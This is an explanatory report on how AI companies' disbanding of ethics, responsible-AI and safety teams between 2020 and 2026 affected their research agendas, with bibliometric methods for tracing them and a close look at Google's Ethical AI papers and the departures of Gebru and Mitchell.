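# What happened to research agendas when AI companies disbanded their ethics, responsible-AI and long-term safety teams

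## The teams, and what it means for their research to end

Between 2020 and 2026, Google, Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI broke up, scattered or laid off teams whose job was to study the harms and dangers of the companies' own AI systems. The main cases are nine teams. Five of them, at Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta, were what the industry calls responsible-AI teams, which look for bias, opacity or misuse in a company's AI systems and try to reduce it. The other four were at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and worked mostly on severe risks from very capable systems. OpenAI denies that one of its four, the Preparedness team, has ended.

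News coverage of these events dealt mostly with who resigned, who lost their jobs and what they thought of management. What happened to their research is a separate matter. A research agenda is a set of linked questions, methods and tools that a group pursues over several years, and it can continue after the group disbands or decline while the group still exists.

### The research

Fairness research studies whether an automated system works worse for some groups of people than for others, and how to measure and reduce the difference. Face recognition is the usual example. Engadget noted in *What's going on at Google AI?* that Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team, was a leading researcher on racial discrepancies in such systems. Much of this work consists of algorithmic audits, which systematically test how an automated system treats different people or kinds of content.

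Alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the founding statement of its Superalignment team, OpenAI warned that this method will stop working as systems improve, because people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI calls such systems superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is less advanced, a single system about as smart as a person.

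Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Under OpenAI's 2023 plan, the team meant to check whether a model was aligned by automating two searches. The search for problematic behaviour, like ordinary testing, needs only the model's outputs, while the search for problematic internals needs access to its workings. Interpretability was therefore part of a larger alignment programme at OpenAI. A team can pursue several agendas, and one may end while others continue.

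### Three kinds of team

What a team leaves behind depends a good deal on what the company wanted from it and on whom it answered to.

A research-lab group sits in a company's research division, answers to the head of research and mainly publishes papers. Google's Ethical AI team was one. A member told BloombergQuint that the team existed because Margaret Mitchell, who later co-led it with Gebru, had pushed for it (*Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*). It belonged to Google Brain, the company's AI research unit (Fortune, 2021). Marian Croak, the vice president who took it over in February 2021, reported to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research (VentureBeat, February 2021). OpenAI's Superalignment team was also a research-lab group. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led it together. The vice president of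 research told the team whether it would get extra computing power, according to Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

A product team works inside the division that builds and ships products, and it answers to executives responsible for launches. It produces advice, tools and reviews. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team employed engineers, designers and philosophers. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, they devised a role-playing game to help designers imagine the harm a product might do and wrote memos on the risks of particular launches. John Montgomery, corporate vice president of AI, decided the team's future. Meta's Responsible Innovation team did similar work. According to Taylor (2022), *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, its engineers and ethics experts consulted outside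 privacy specialists, users and academics about new products and updates. Little of this work has to be published as papers, so outsiders have a harder time following it.

A central policy office writes rules for the whole company or advises its leaders. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which outlasted Ethics and Society, is the clearest example. A former member of Ethics and Society told Platformer that product staff would read the office's principles without seeing how they applied, and that Ethics and Society's job was to show them and "to create rules in areas where there were none". OpenAI's nearest equivalent was AGI Readiness. Its leader, Miles Brundage, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he advised the company's executives and board. He also credited the teams he had led there with influential publications on AI regulation and the effects of language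 models on society, so AGI Readiness was partly a research group.

Other teams fit the scheme less well. Twitter's machine-learning ethics team (officially Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability) began in the research organisation and, according to TechPoint, moved out in 2020 to work alongside product teams. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). It mainly produced judgements about models before release. OpenAI set up Mission Alignment under Josh Achiam in September 2024, and Platformer covered the team in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. It was hardly a research team. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express's *After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission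 alignment team*, OpenAI described it as a "support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission.

### How the teams ended

Journalists describe nearly all of these teams as "disbanded", without distinguishing cases that differ in ways that matter for research. A company dissolves a team when the team ceases to exist, disperses it when the members move to other teams, and lays it off when the members lose their jobs. More than one of these terms can apply to the same team. Twitter dissolved its team by laying it off. VentureBeat reported in November 2022 that the entire team had been cut in the mass layoffs, which Gizmodo followed through posts by about half a dozen members on and around 4 November. OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment by dispersing it. Microsoft moved most of Ethics and Society to other teams in October 2022 and laid off the rest the following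 March, so the team was largely dispersed but still existed for the five months in between.

Google did none of these things to Ethical AI as a whole. The team lost both its leaders and then came under Croak. Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that the company had put her in charge of all its responsible-AI groups.

A researcher who loses her job also loses access to the company's data and models, though she may pursue the same questions at another employer. One who is moved to a different team keeps that access but gets a manager with other priorities. Reassigning researchers can therefore do more to stop a line of work than dismissing them, even if it looks gentler.

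Meta's Responsible AI team, which worked on fairness in the company's AI systems and was separate from Responsible Innovation, drew less coverage than the others. In May 2024, Axios's *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) listed Meta among the companies whose reorganisations had scattered safety and responsibility teams, but did not name the team. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a change the company reportedly described as "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). On 18 August a spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the same quote. Both sides agree that senior staff in charge of separate subjects, such as biological and cyber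 risk, now run the work. They disagree only on whether that arrangement is still a team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW updated its own.

*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) quotes an OpenAI statement that discusses Brundage's plans but gives no reason for disbanding his AGI Readiness team.

Dashes mark gaps.

| Company | Team | Formed | Reported size | Date and manner of its end | Company's stated reason | Coverage |
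|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Ethical AI | 2017; Gebru and Mitchell co-led it from 2018 | — | Late 2020 to February 2021: both leads left (each said Google fired her); Google put the team and nine others under Croak | Croak called for more "diplomatic" conversations about AI harms | Engadget, VentureBeat, Fortune |
| Twitter | Machine-learning ethics | —; alongside product teams from 2020 | — | November 2022: Twitter laid off the team | — | VentureBeat, TechPoint |
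| Microsoft | Ethics and Society | — | About 30 in 2020; about 7 from October 2022 | October 2022: Microsoft moved most members to other teams; March 2023: it laid off the rest | More people in product teams and the Office of Responsible AI now share the responsibility | Platformer |
| Meta | Responsible Innovation | 2018 | About two dozen | September 2022: Meta dissolved the team and expected to reassign most members, without a guarantee for all | Meta remained committed to the team's goals | Taylor |
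| Meta | Responsible AI | — | — | By May 2024: Meta dispersed the team | The work should happen throughout the company, outside a silo | Axios |
| OpenAI | Superalignment | July 2023 | About 25 at the end | May 2024: both leaders resigned; OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its members | Closer integration with the research teams | Kahn, Axios |
| OpenAI | AGI Readiness | — | — | October 2024: its leader resigned; OpenAI distributed the members among other teams | — | Brundage, Meyer |
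| OpenAI | Mission Alignment | September 2024 | 7 | Early 2026: OpenAI dissolved the team and transferred its members | A support function whose work continues throughout the organisation | Platformer, The Indian Express |
| OpenAI | Preparedness (disputed) | — | — | End of July 2026, according to the Financial Times: OpenAI split the work among existing teams; OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team | "Streamlining", in the first reports | TNW, Dent, ETV Bharat |

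The companies gave similar reasons for disbanding quite different teams. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each argued in some form that the work would continue across the company. This argument has merit. As TNW put it, warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed away and ignored, whereas specialists who sit with the engineers see problems earlier. Critics summarised by Axios reply that only a dedicated team can secure resources and a say in the company's decisions. Either side could be right about how to review products, but that would not settle anything about research.

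Later publications can support or contradict a company's claim that "the work continues," but the claim should not count for much by itself. Montgomery told Microsoft's team in October 2022 that it was "evolving" and would not go away, but the company eliminated it five months later.

### What can become of an agenda

By the time a company dissolves a team, much of the team's agenda already exists outside it, in papers, public code and what former members know. Some agendas are also older than the teams working on them. OpenAI's Superalignment team took in the researchers of an earlier alignment team, and OpenAI said at the launch that it expected many other teams to contribute.

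A company's safety work can also shrink without a team being disbanded, which is easier to miss because nobody announces it. In August, Fortune (2024) reported that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned, told the magazine that the departures were uncoordinated, a matter of "people sort of individually giving up". A list of dissolved teams captures only part of such a decline.

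An agenda can have four outcomes:

- It continued inside the company. When OpenAI broke up AGI Readiness, the economic research sub-team moved as a unit to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji.
- It moved out with its people. Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker left Google's Ethical AI team in February 2022 for the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which Gebru had founded, as Tech Brew (2022) reported.
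- Unconnected researchers took it up. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had posted a "responsible innovation toolkit" publicly, and a university group that built on it without any former member of the team would be an instance.
- It ceased. After the Twitter layoffs Joan Deitchman, a manager on the ethics team, listed its research on algorithmic amplification (how a ranking system spreads some posts further than others) and its work on ethics tools, and concluded, in a post that ForkLog reproduced, "All that is gone."

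Deitchman's post is good evidence that the work stopped at Twitter. It can't be evidence that the work stopped everywhere, because nobody knew that day what her colleagues or anyone else would later publish. Hanna and Baker's move is similarly limited as evidence, because people can change subjects when they change employers.

A large agenda often meets more than one of these outcomes. In October 2024 the economic part of AGI Readiness stayed at OpenAI, while Brundage left to do policy research in the non-profit sector. Research that continues inside a company may not continue for long. Brundage wrote that he was working with Achiam to transfer some of the team's projects to Mission Alignment, which OpenAI also dissolved little more than a year later.

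## How publications and affiliations show whether a line of research stopped

Every research paper gives its date, its authors and their employers, so a line of research can be followed after a company dissolves the team behind it, even if nobody at the company will discuss it. The method comes from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, which mostly compares universities, countries or whole disciplines but has also been used to follow individuals. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), which opens with Gebru's dismissal from Google, used bibliographic data to measure the flow of researchers from universities into companies. Studying a disbanded team means doing the same for a few dozen people, some of whom move to universities and others to rival companies.

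### The steps

1. Choose the anchor papers. An anchor paper is a publication that defines an agenda, because it introduces the question, the method or the dataset that later work uses. Most agendas need several. Whoever does the tracing should choose them before looking at what became of the authors, since it is easy, in hindsight, to pick papers whose authors all carried on or all gave up.
2. List the authors and mark who was on the team. Interns, university partners and colleagues from other departments often sign the same papers. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), a paper on internal auditing, has nine authors, Mitchell and Gebru among them.
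3. Look up each author's later papers in a bibliographic database such as OpenAlex, which is free, or Scopus, which is commercial. Record where the author worked and on what. Someone who changed employer and kept the topic took the agenda along. Someone who changed both did not.
4. Count the company's later papers on the topic, whoever wrote them, and count separately the papers of outside groups that include no former member. Shared papers need a rule. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, give each institution a fraction, so that a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, adds half a paper to OpenAI's total.
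5. Check the code and datasets. When did anyone last change them, does anyone answer bug reports, and can a stranger still download the data? A finished dataset may need no changes for years, so silence there means little. A toolkit that no longer runs on current software is better evidence of neglect.
6. Compare the result with a similar topic, over the same years, at a company that kept its team.

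Of the four outcomes an agenda can have, "ceased" is the hardest to establish, because it is inferred from finding no further papers by the company, the former members or outsiders. A search may find nothing only because the database is missing papers, and it can be missing many. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex and had to collect them from the company's website. They also noticed that their data lacked OpenAI's main paper on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. The database held an earlier version with no citations attached. Anyone who had picked that paper as an anchor would have seen no sign that anyone had followed it up.

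Database records of employers are also unreliable, because many preprints (papers posted online before peer review) arrive without a usable affiliation. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) examined AI preprints and found that a fair number of those labelled "unknown" were joint work by universities and companies. So for a team of 20 people, it is worth looking up each person's employer by hand.

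### An invented example

In a hypothetical example with made-up figures, a company publishes 10 papers a year on a topic, then dissolves the team that wrote them. The next year it publishes 9, all from work that was already in review, and the year after that 3. Former members, now working elsewhere, publish 4 papers a year on the topic. Groups with no connection to the team go from 20 papers a year to 30.

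| Papers on the topic | Last year with the team | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Former members, elsewhere | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Unconnected groups | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 38 | 37 |

An observer's conclusion depends on which papers they count and when. One year after the team closed, someone looking only at the company's papers would see almost no change, and a spokesperson could cite the 9 papers as proof that the work continues. A year later the company's count is down 70%, and the same observer could conclude that the agenda has nearly ended. Counting the former members' 4 papers could instead suggest that the research moved elsewhere. Output from unconnected groups grew by half, which could mean that others have taken up the topic. Someone who counts all the papers together would find 37, up from 30, and may see no sign of a loss.

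It is better to count the company and its former members together. Between them they went from 10 papers to 7, and 4 of the 7 now come from outside the company. The team's own line of research shrank by about a third and mostly left the company. Whether the 10 extra papers by unconnected researchers make up for the 3 missing ones depends on what is in them. If the team worked on the company's private usage data and the unconnected researchers work on public data, the extra papers may replace none of the lost ones. Checking how many of them cite an anchor paper or use its method is a start, but someone also has to read them.

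The comparison company matters just as much. Suppose a competitor kept its team and went from 10 papers to 12 over the same two years. The estimated effect of the closure is then the change at the company minus the change at the competitor:

(3 − 10) − (12 − 10) = −9 papers a year.

Now suppose that the competitor fell from 10 papers to 6, because both companies had become more secretive. The estimate becomes

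(3 − 10) − (6 − 10) = −3,

so the closure explains fewer than half of the 7 missing papers. Economists call this calculation difference in differences. It rests on the assumption that the two companies would have moved in parallel if neither had closed anything, which is a lot to ask of two AI companies.

### What distorts the counts

The 9 papers in the example appeared because of publication lag. Work submitted to a conference takes months to appear, so a company's output in the year after a closure mostly reflects decisions made before it. The most recent year in any dataset also tends to be incomplete. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 empirical papers, counts 49 papers from 2024 and 21 from 2025, but its search for 2025 papers ended in August. Citations take even longer to accumulate. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*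 (2026), which covers 13 conferences up to 2024, warns that work from after 2020 has not had time to collect its full share of citations. Publication counts cannot yet show whether research stopped at OpenAI's Preparedness team, whose status changed in July 2026.

Companies have also become less willing to publish. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, Google's merged AI laboratory. They cite reports that the laboratory may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and say it has moved from pure research towards building Gemini. Either change would reduce its output on a topic whether or not it had closed a team. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no commercial chatbots, so part of the decline may come from papers not yet added to the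 database.

According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, the number of industry papers peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has declined since. Google's Ethical AI team lost its leaders, Gebru and Mitchell, in late 2020 and early 2021, near the end of that peak, so a drop in Google's fairness papers after 2021 would be unsurprising even if they had stayed. Attributing a drop to the team's troubles would require showing that fairness papers fell by more than Google's papers on other subjects. In the same study, industry papers now document code and data better than academic papers do, possibly because companies publish only work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage. A line of research can therefore shrink while its papers remain well documented. Companies may also lose little by leaving the conferences,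 because large technology companies depend less than they used to on top conferences for citations and visibility, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025).

Researchers also rename their subjects, so research on how a model treats different people can disappear from a count of ethics papers and reappear in a count of alignment papers without anyone having stopped. Strauss and colleagues allowed each paper one category, and they classified several papers on sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of agreeing too readily with its user) under alignment when they might have chosen the social effects of deployed products. They also observed that companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's personality, to be fixed before release, while academics traditionally treat it as a statistical property to measure. Following authors and citations partly corrects for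 this relabeling, since people who build on an anchor paper usually cite it whatever they now call their field.

Trends across AI research can make the effect of disbanding a team look smaller or larger than it was. The outside groups in the example increased their output by 50% in two years, but the whole field was growing too. *Whose Safety?* (2026) includes yearly paper counts for the main AI conferences. NeurIPS grew from 2,671 papers in 2022 to 4,034 in 2024, also about 50%, while ICML and ICLR more than doubled. A topic that grew by half in those years would have kept its share at NeurIPS and lost share at the other two. Researchers also change subjects as the field does, so a former team member who switches from face recognition to language models might have done so even if she had kept her job.

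Research that grows outside companies may also be of a different kind. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* covers 161 papers on what companies do about the harms of their systems, and the number of these papers rose from 2 in 2019 to 49 in 2024. Academics took part in 87% of them and people at companies in about 20%. The main method was interviews, which 106 papers used. Outsiders' interest in corporate practice evidently grew while companies were disbanding teams, but interviewing engineers about a product is different from testing it with the company's data.

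The largest gap in the publication record is work that was never meant to be published. A researcher interviewed for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) recalled publishing a paper on the limits of some models for describing images, only to learn that a product team had already built those models into new features to meet a quarterly goal. Product teams "generally don't read our paper or guidelines", the researcher said. Another had watched a team add face recognition to tools for the company's own workers, against the research group's internal guidelines. Publication databases don't include those guidelines, or the memos and launch reviews that teams such as Microsoft's Ethics and Society produced. A publication count for such a team may therefore be zero both before and after it closed. A third interviewee said that earlier layoffs of AI-ethics researchers had discouraged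 colleagues from telling managers about possible harms. Tracing the members of a closed team would miss that effect, because it falls on people who kept their jobs.

### Counting the whole industry

Several groups of researchers have counted companies' papers on safety or responsibility on a larger scale. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how many companies do responsible AI research, which they define as critical work on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI. According to a summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, 3.3% of 1,771 companies with AI patents showed meaningful engagement with this research, as did about 11.2% of the 519 companies that publish AI research. Both percentages come to about 58 companies, so they probably describe the same group as a share of different totals.

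Companies are also much scarcer at responsible-AI conferences than at conventional AI conferences, according to the same summary. All such figures depend on what counts as responsible-AI research, and misclassified papers distort the count more when it covers a single company and topic, because there are far fewer papers. The word "fairness", for instance, also appears in research on sharing network capacity. The study appeared in May 2024, too early to show what happened to research after any of the closures at OpenAI. Its low figures also mean that few companies could serve as a comparison for one that closed its responsible-AI team.

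For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected every paper they could find from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, published between January 2022 and July 2024, on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They included papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author worked there. They sorted the 80 papers by hand into 11 categories, using a language model as a check. Of these, 31 (39%) were about better ways of using human feedback in training, 19 (24%) were about interpretability, 10 were about robustness and 9 were about safety evaluations. Another five categories shared the remaining 11 papers. The last two categories, the safety of interacting AI systems and methods for controlling a model that may be working against its developers, had none.

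A company could be working in a category even if the report counted zero papers from it. Delaney and colleagues point out that DeepMind has a team on game theory and multi-agent systems and has published tests of how such systems cooperate. Those papers fell outside the sample because the title lacked a search term, the first author worked elsewhere or the company's website had no link. An error in their code also excluded some papers from the first version of the report, which they corrected in September 2024. The text credits Anthropic with 12 of "17" interpretability papers although the category has 19, a mismatch that may be left over from that error.

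They considered unpublished research more carefully than most. They argue that work on robustness can help attackers, and that work that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, which gives a company a reason to keep it from competitors. So they judged, for each category of research, whether reputation, regulation and product quality would push a company to do the work even if it didn't publish the results. These judgments are informed guesses, but they are better than assuming that a company did no research because it published none.

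The report by Delaney and colleagues is poorly suited to showing whether research stopped when a team closed. It gives a single total for a 31-month period that includes Superalignment's entire existence, from July 2023 to May 2024, and ends little more than two months after that team closed. It also excludes fairness and bias, which the responsible-AI teams worked on, and counts Google Brain, the home of Google's Ethical AI team, only from April 2023, when Google merged it with DeepMind.

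Strauss and colleagues have the widest sample, 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They kept papers whose title or abstract contained one of two dozen words such as "bias", "control" or "risk", then had a language model discard the false matches, which left 1,178 on safety and reliability. Dividing the credit for each paper among its authors gave the companies 255 and the universities 438. About 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI, and 6% of the universities', dealt with subjects that Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. The companies had 8 papers on misinformation and the universities had 53.

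They claim in their summary that only academics now pay attention to research on ethics and bias, but in the detailed results they describe it only as far more prominent in academic work than in companies' work. This contrast is what one would expect after companies broke up several fairness teams. It would also appear if the industry had lost interest in fairness first and then closed the teams, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

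The sample is poorly suited to that purpose for other reasons too. To be included, a paper had to mention language models, transformers (the network design behind most of them) or a similar term. That would usually exclude studies of bias in face recognition or in the ranking of social-media posts, which were central subjects for the earlier responsible-AI teams. A researcher who leaves Google for a small non-profit drops out of the data unless a co-author works at one of the eleven institutions, so work that moved with its people can look like work that ended. If she lists both employers during the move, Strauss and colleagues credit her entirely to Google. Google DeepMind also supplies 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers on generative AI, nearly two-thirds, so a new publishing rule there can look like a trend across the industry.

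Studies from 2026 provide better data. *Whose Safety?* uses 69,344 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 to track the shares of safety and ethics research each year, along with the words that abstracts use for harm to people. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares 1,775 papers from the two main AI-ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. Because safety researchers often release their work as preprints or blog posts, the safety collection also draws on the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Counting only conference papers would therefore undercount the work of a group like Superalignment more than that of a group like Ethical AI. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) is a comparative case study of responsible AI under competitive pressure rather than a count of papers.

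None of these studies measures a team's output before and after its company closed it, and no published study seems to have done so. Strauss and colleagues come closest, with yearly totals for each company, but those totals combine the closed team's output with that of every other group that publishes. Separating the team's output would require a list of its members, which companies do not publish. Researchers would have to compile one for each team from the author lines of old papers, farewell posts and press reports.

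## Google's Ethical AI team, 2020-2021

Four papers from 2018 to 2021 contain most of the Ethical AI team's agenda, and they build on one another. Two propose standard documents for datasets and models, and a third proposes a way for companies to audit their own systems, using those documents as evidence. The fourth criticises large language models, partly because nobody had documented their training text.

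### Documenting data and models

Gebru did much of the work on datasets at Microsoft, before she joined Google. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like those supplied with electronic components such as capacitors. Its creators would answer questions, worded to discourage yes-or-no answers, about the dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the process because they wanted the questions to make creators think while they could still change course. Gebru was the only one of the paper's seven authors who gave Google as her employer, so this part of the agenda never depended on the Google team alone.

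Model cards came from Google. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record in nine sections.

| Section | Contents | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Readers can spot conflicts of interest and match known faults to a version |
| Intended use | Expected tasks and users, and uses to avoid | It works like the warning label on a toy |
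| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect results | A face detector may do worse in dim light or with another camera |
| Metrics | The error rates reported, and the threshold for a decision | People under surveillance fear false matches, while those watching them fear missed ones |
| Evaluation data | The test sets and why the developers chose them | Others can repeat the tests if the data are public |
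| Training data | As much as the company can disclose, at least the balance between groups | It indicates which biases the model may have learned |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | An average can hide errors that fall mostly on a few people |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them | It puts the developers' reasoning on record |
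| Caveats and recommendations | Missing tests and missing groups | It tells the next tester what remains to be done |

The quantitative analyses section of a model card matters most. Mitchell and colleagues filled in a card for a model that detects smiles in celebrity photographs. When the model labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Their other card compared two versions of Google's Perspective tool, which scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did better.

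"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a model card's value depends on the honesty of the person who writes it. It recommends outside audits as well, because any standard seemed unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon.

### Auditing from the inside

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues approached the same problem from within the company. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and the ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, which has Google as a partner. Outside auditors usually see only a system's outputs, and only after launch. Employees can inspect the training data and unfinished versions, interview the engineers, and recommend that the company drop the product.

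They illustrated the method with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens families for child abuse. The audit has five stages:

1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the system is for and whom it might harm, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They barely touch the system itself.
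2. Mapping. They find out who built which part, interview those people, and start a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design can fail. A false alarm from the abuse tool could break up a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.
3. Artifact collection. They gather the project's documents, including datasheets and model cards. If documents are missing, they may be able to make the product team write them.
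4. Testing. They try to make the system fail, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. The photo booth turns out to work worse for some groups of customers.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's stated principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and file everything in a permanent record modelled on those that makers of medical devices keep. The photo booth can go ahead after retraining on more varied faces and some privacy changes. The company might cancel the abuse tool.

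The paper describes how an audit would proceed but includes no audit of a real Google product, so it doesn't show that an audit has ever changed a launch. Raji and colleagues also did not specify how unequal a system's results may be before it fails the audit. They acknowledged that internal auditors share their employer's interests and could end up merely managing its reputation.

### The critique of large language models

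A language model learns to predict words from large amounts of text. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether these models were becoming too big. The largest of the twelve they listed was Google's Switch-C, with about 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. They argued from earlier research, including work on the energy used in training, and ran no experiments.

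Bender and colleagues' argument was largely about training data. Even a huge sample of the web represents humanity poorly, because some people post more than others and some sites attract more links. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can make this worse. The dataset behind Switch-C left out any page containing one of about 400 "bad" words, which removed pornography but also, they expected, much of what gay and transgender people write for one another. A dataset can also grow too large for anyone to document afterwards, and then nobody can trace where a bias came from. They called this "documentation debt" and advised developers to collect only as much text as they could document.

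Bender and colleagues also argued that a language model learns which words go together without learning what they mean. They cited studies in which models lost their high scores on tests of understanding once researchers removed accidental clues from the questions. Readers supply the missing meaning, because people look for an intention behind any fluent sentence. The "stochastic parrots" of the paper's title are systems that string words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". The danger is that people will treat such text as a statement for which somebody is accountable. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software had turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

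A reader can reject the claim about meaning and still accept most of the others. Even a model that understood its training text would have learned from a skewed, undocumented sample, and it would still be unclear who was responsible for its mistakes.

Bender and colleagues considered the objection that turning away from larger language models could hurt people they meant to protect, since these models had helped to improve speech recognition, which provides captions for deaf people. They replied that the largest models were usually too slow for live captioning and that there were other ways to improve it. If large models did prove essential, they wrote, researchers should look for safeguards such as watermarks in generated text.

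### How the leaders left

The paper was submitted to a conference in October 2020. According to an open letter by Gebru's colleagues, quoted in The Swaddle's *Open Letters by Tech Industry, Google Employees Criticize Google's Lack of Transparency*, Google approved it that month and withdrew its permission in November without written feedback. According to Gebru, whose account is summarised in The New Republic's *Who Gets a Say in Our Dystopian Tech Future?*, a manager told her to retract the paper or take her name off it. She offered to remove her name if Google explained the review and agreed on a procedure for future papers, and said she would otherwise leave at a later date. Google responded in early December by accepting her resignation with immediate effect, but she says it fired her. Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* dates her exit to nine days before the conference accepted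 the paper.

Google has maintained that Timnit Gebru resigned. Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, told staff that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper she co-wrote, ignored relevant work, such as research on making large models more efficient. The version published in March 2021 does discuss smaller and cheaper models, though those passages may date from after the dispute began.

The paper was probably not the only cause of Gebru's exit. Shortly before it, she sent colleagues an email criticising Google's record on hiring minorities, The Swaddle reported. Gebru says on her Mastodon profile that Google fired her for writing about the dangers of language models and for raising workplace discrimination. Her biography at DAIR, the research institute she later founded, mentions only discrimination as the reason.

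Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies. The paper appeared the next month with four names on it, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to a note at the end, seven people wrote it, and their employer had required some of them to remove their names. Bender (2022) listed all seven in slides for a talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. Besides Mitchell, the missing authors were Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, whom the published paper thanks only for comments and discussion.

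More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition that accused the company of research censorship. Ali Alkhatib, a research fellow at the University of San Francisco, wrote that he could no longer be confident that Google hadn't cut the radical recommendations from its researchers' papers. If his doubts were justified, Google's later papers on fairness may leave out findings that the company didn't allow its researchers to publish.

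Desmond reports in *Update on AI Ethics* that Hanna and Baker resigned to join Gebru's institute a year after Mitchell's firing, and that Hanna published a letter describing a "whiteness problem" at Google and other technology companies. Google also objected to critical research outside ethics. Desmond writes that the company refused to let a group of its researchers publish a rebuttal of a Google paper on chip design, and that it dismissed the group's leader, Satrajit Chatterjee, in May 2022.

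### Documentation spreads

Model cards were in use outside the team around the time its leaders lost their jobs. Bender and colleagues cite one that OpenAI wrote for GPT-3. Google also kept working on documentation. Andrew Zaldivar, who co-wrote the original model-cards paper, published a proposal for "data cards" in 2022 with Mahima Pushkarna and Oddur Kjartansson. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) mentions this proposal, along with a playbook for writing data cards and a toolkit for model cards. Documentation was probably the easiest part of the agenda for Google to keep, since describing a product in a card doesn't require anyone to stop building it.

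Other researchers took up the work on model cards, which began as a voluntary Google proposal in 2018. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, for example, matches the contents of the cards with provisions in the European Union's AI legislation, such as requirements to describe a model's capabilities and limitations and to test it on standard benchmarks. The cards could therefore help show compliance with the law.

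Mitchell became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, whose website hosts models for other people to download. The company raised $100 million in May 2022, and by then developers had built more than 100,000 models on its platform, according to Desmond. Mitchell's group invited outside developers to evaluate models and check code for bias, and worked on licences meant to address harmful uses. Hugging Face suited model cards better than Google did, because anyone choosing a model on the site can read its card first.

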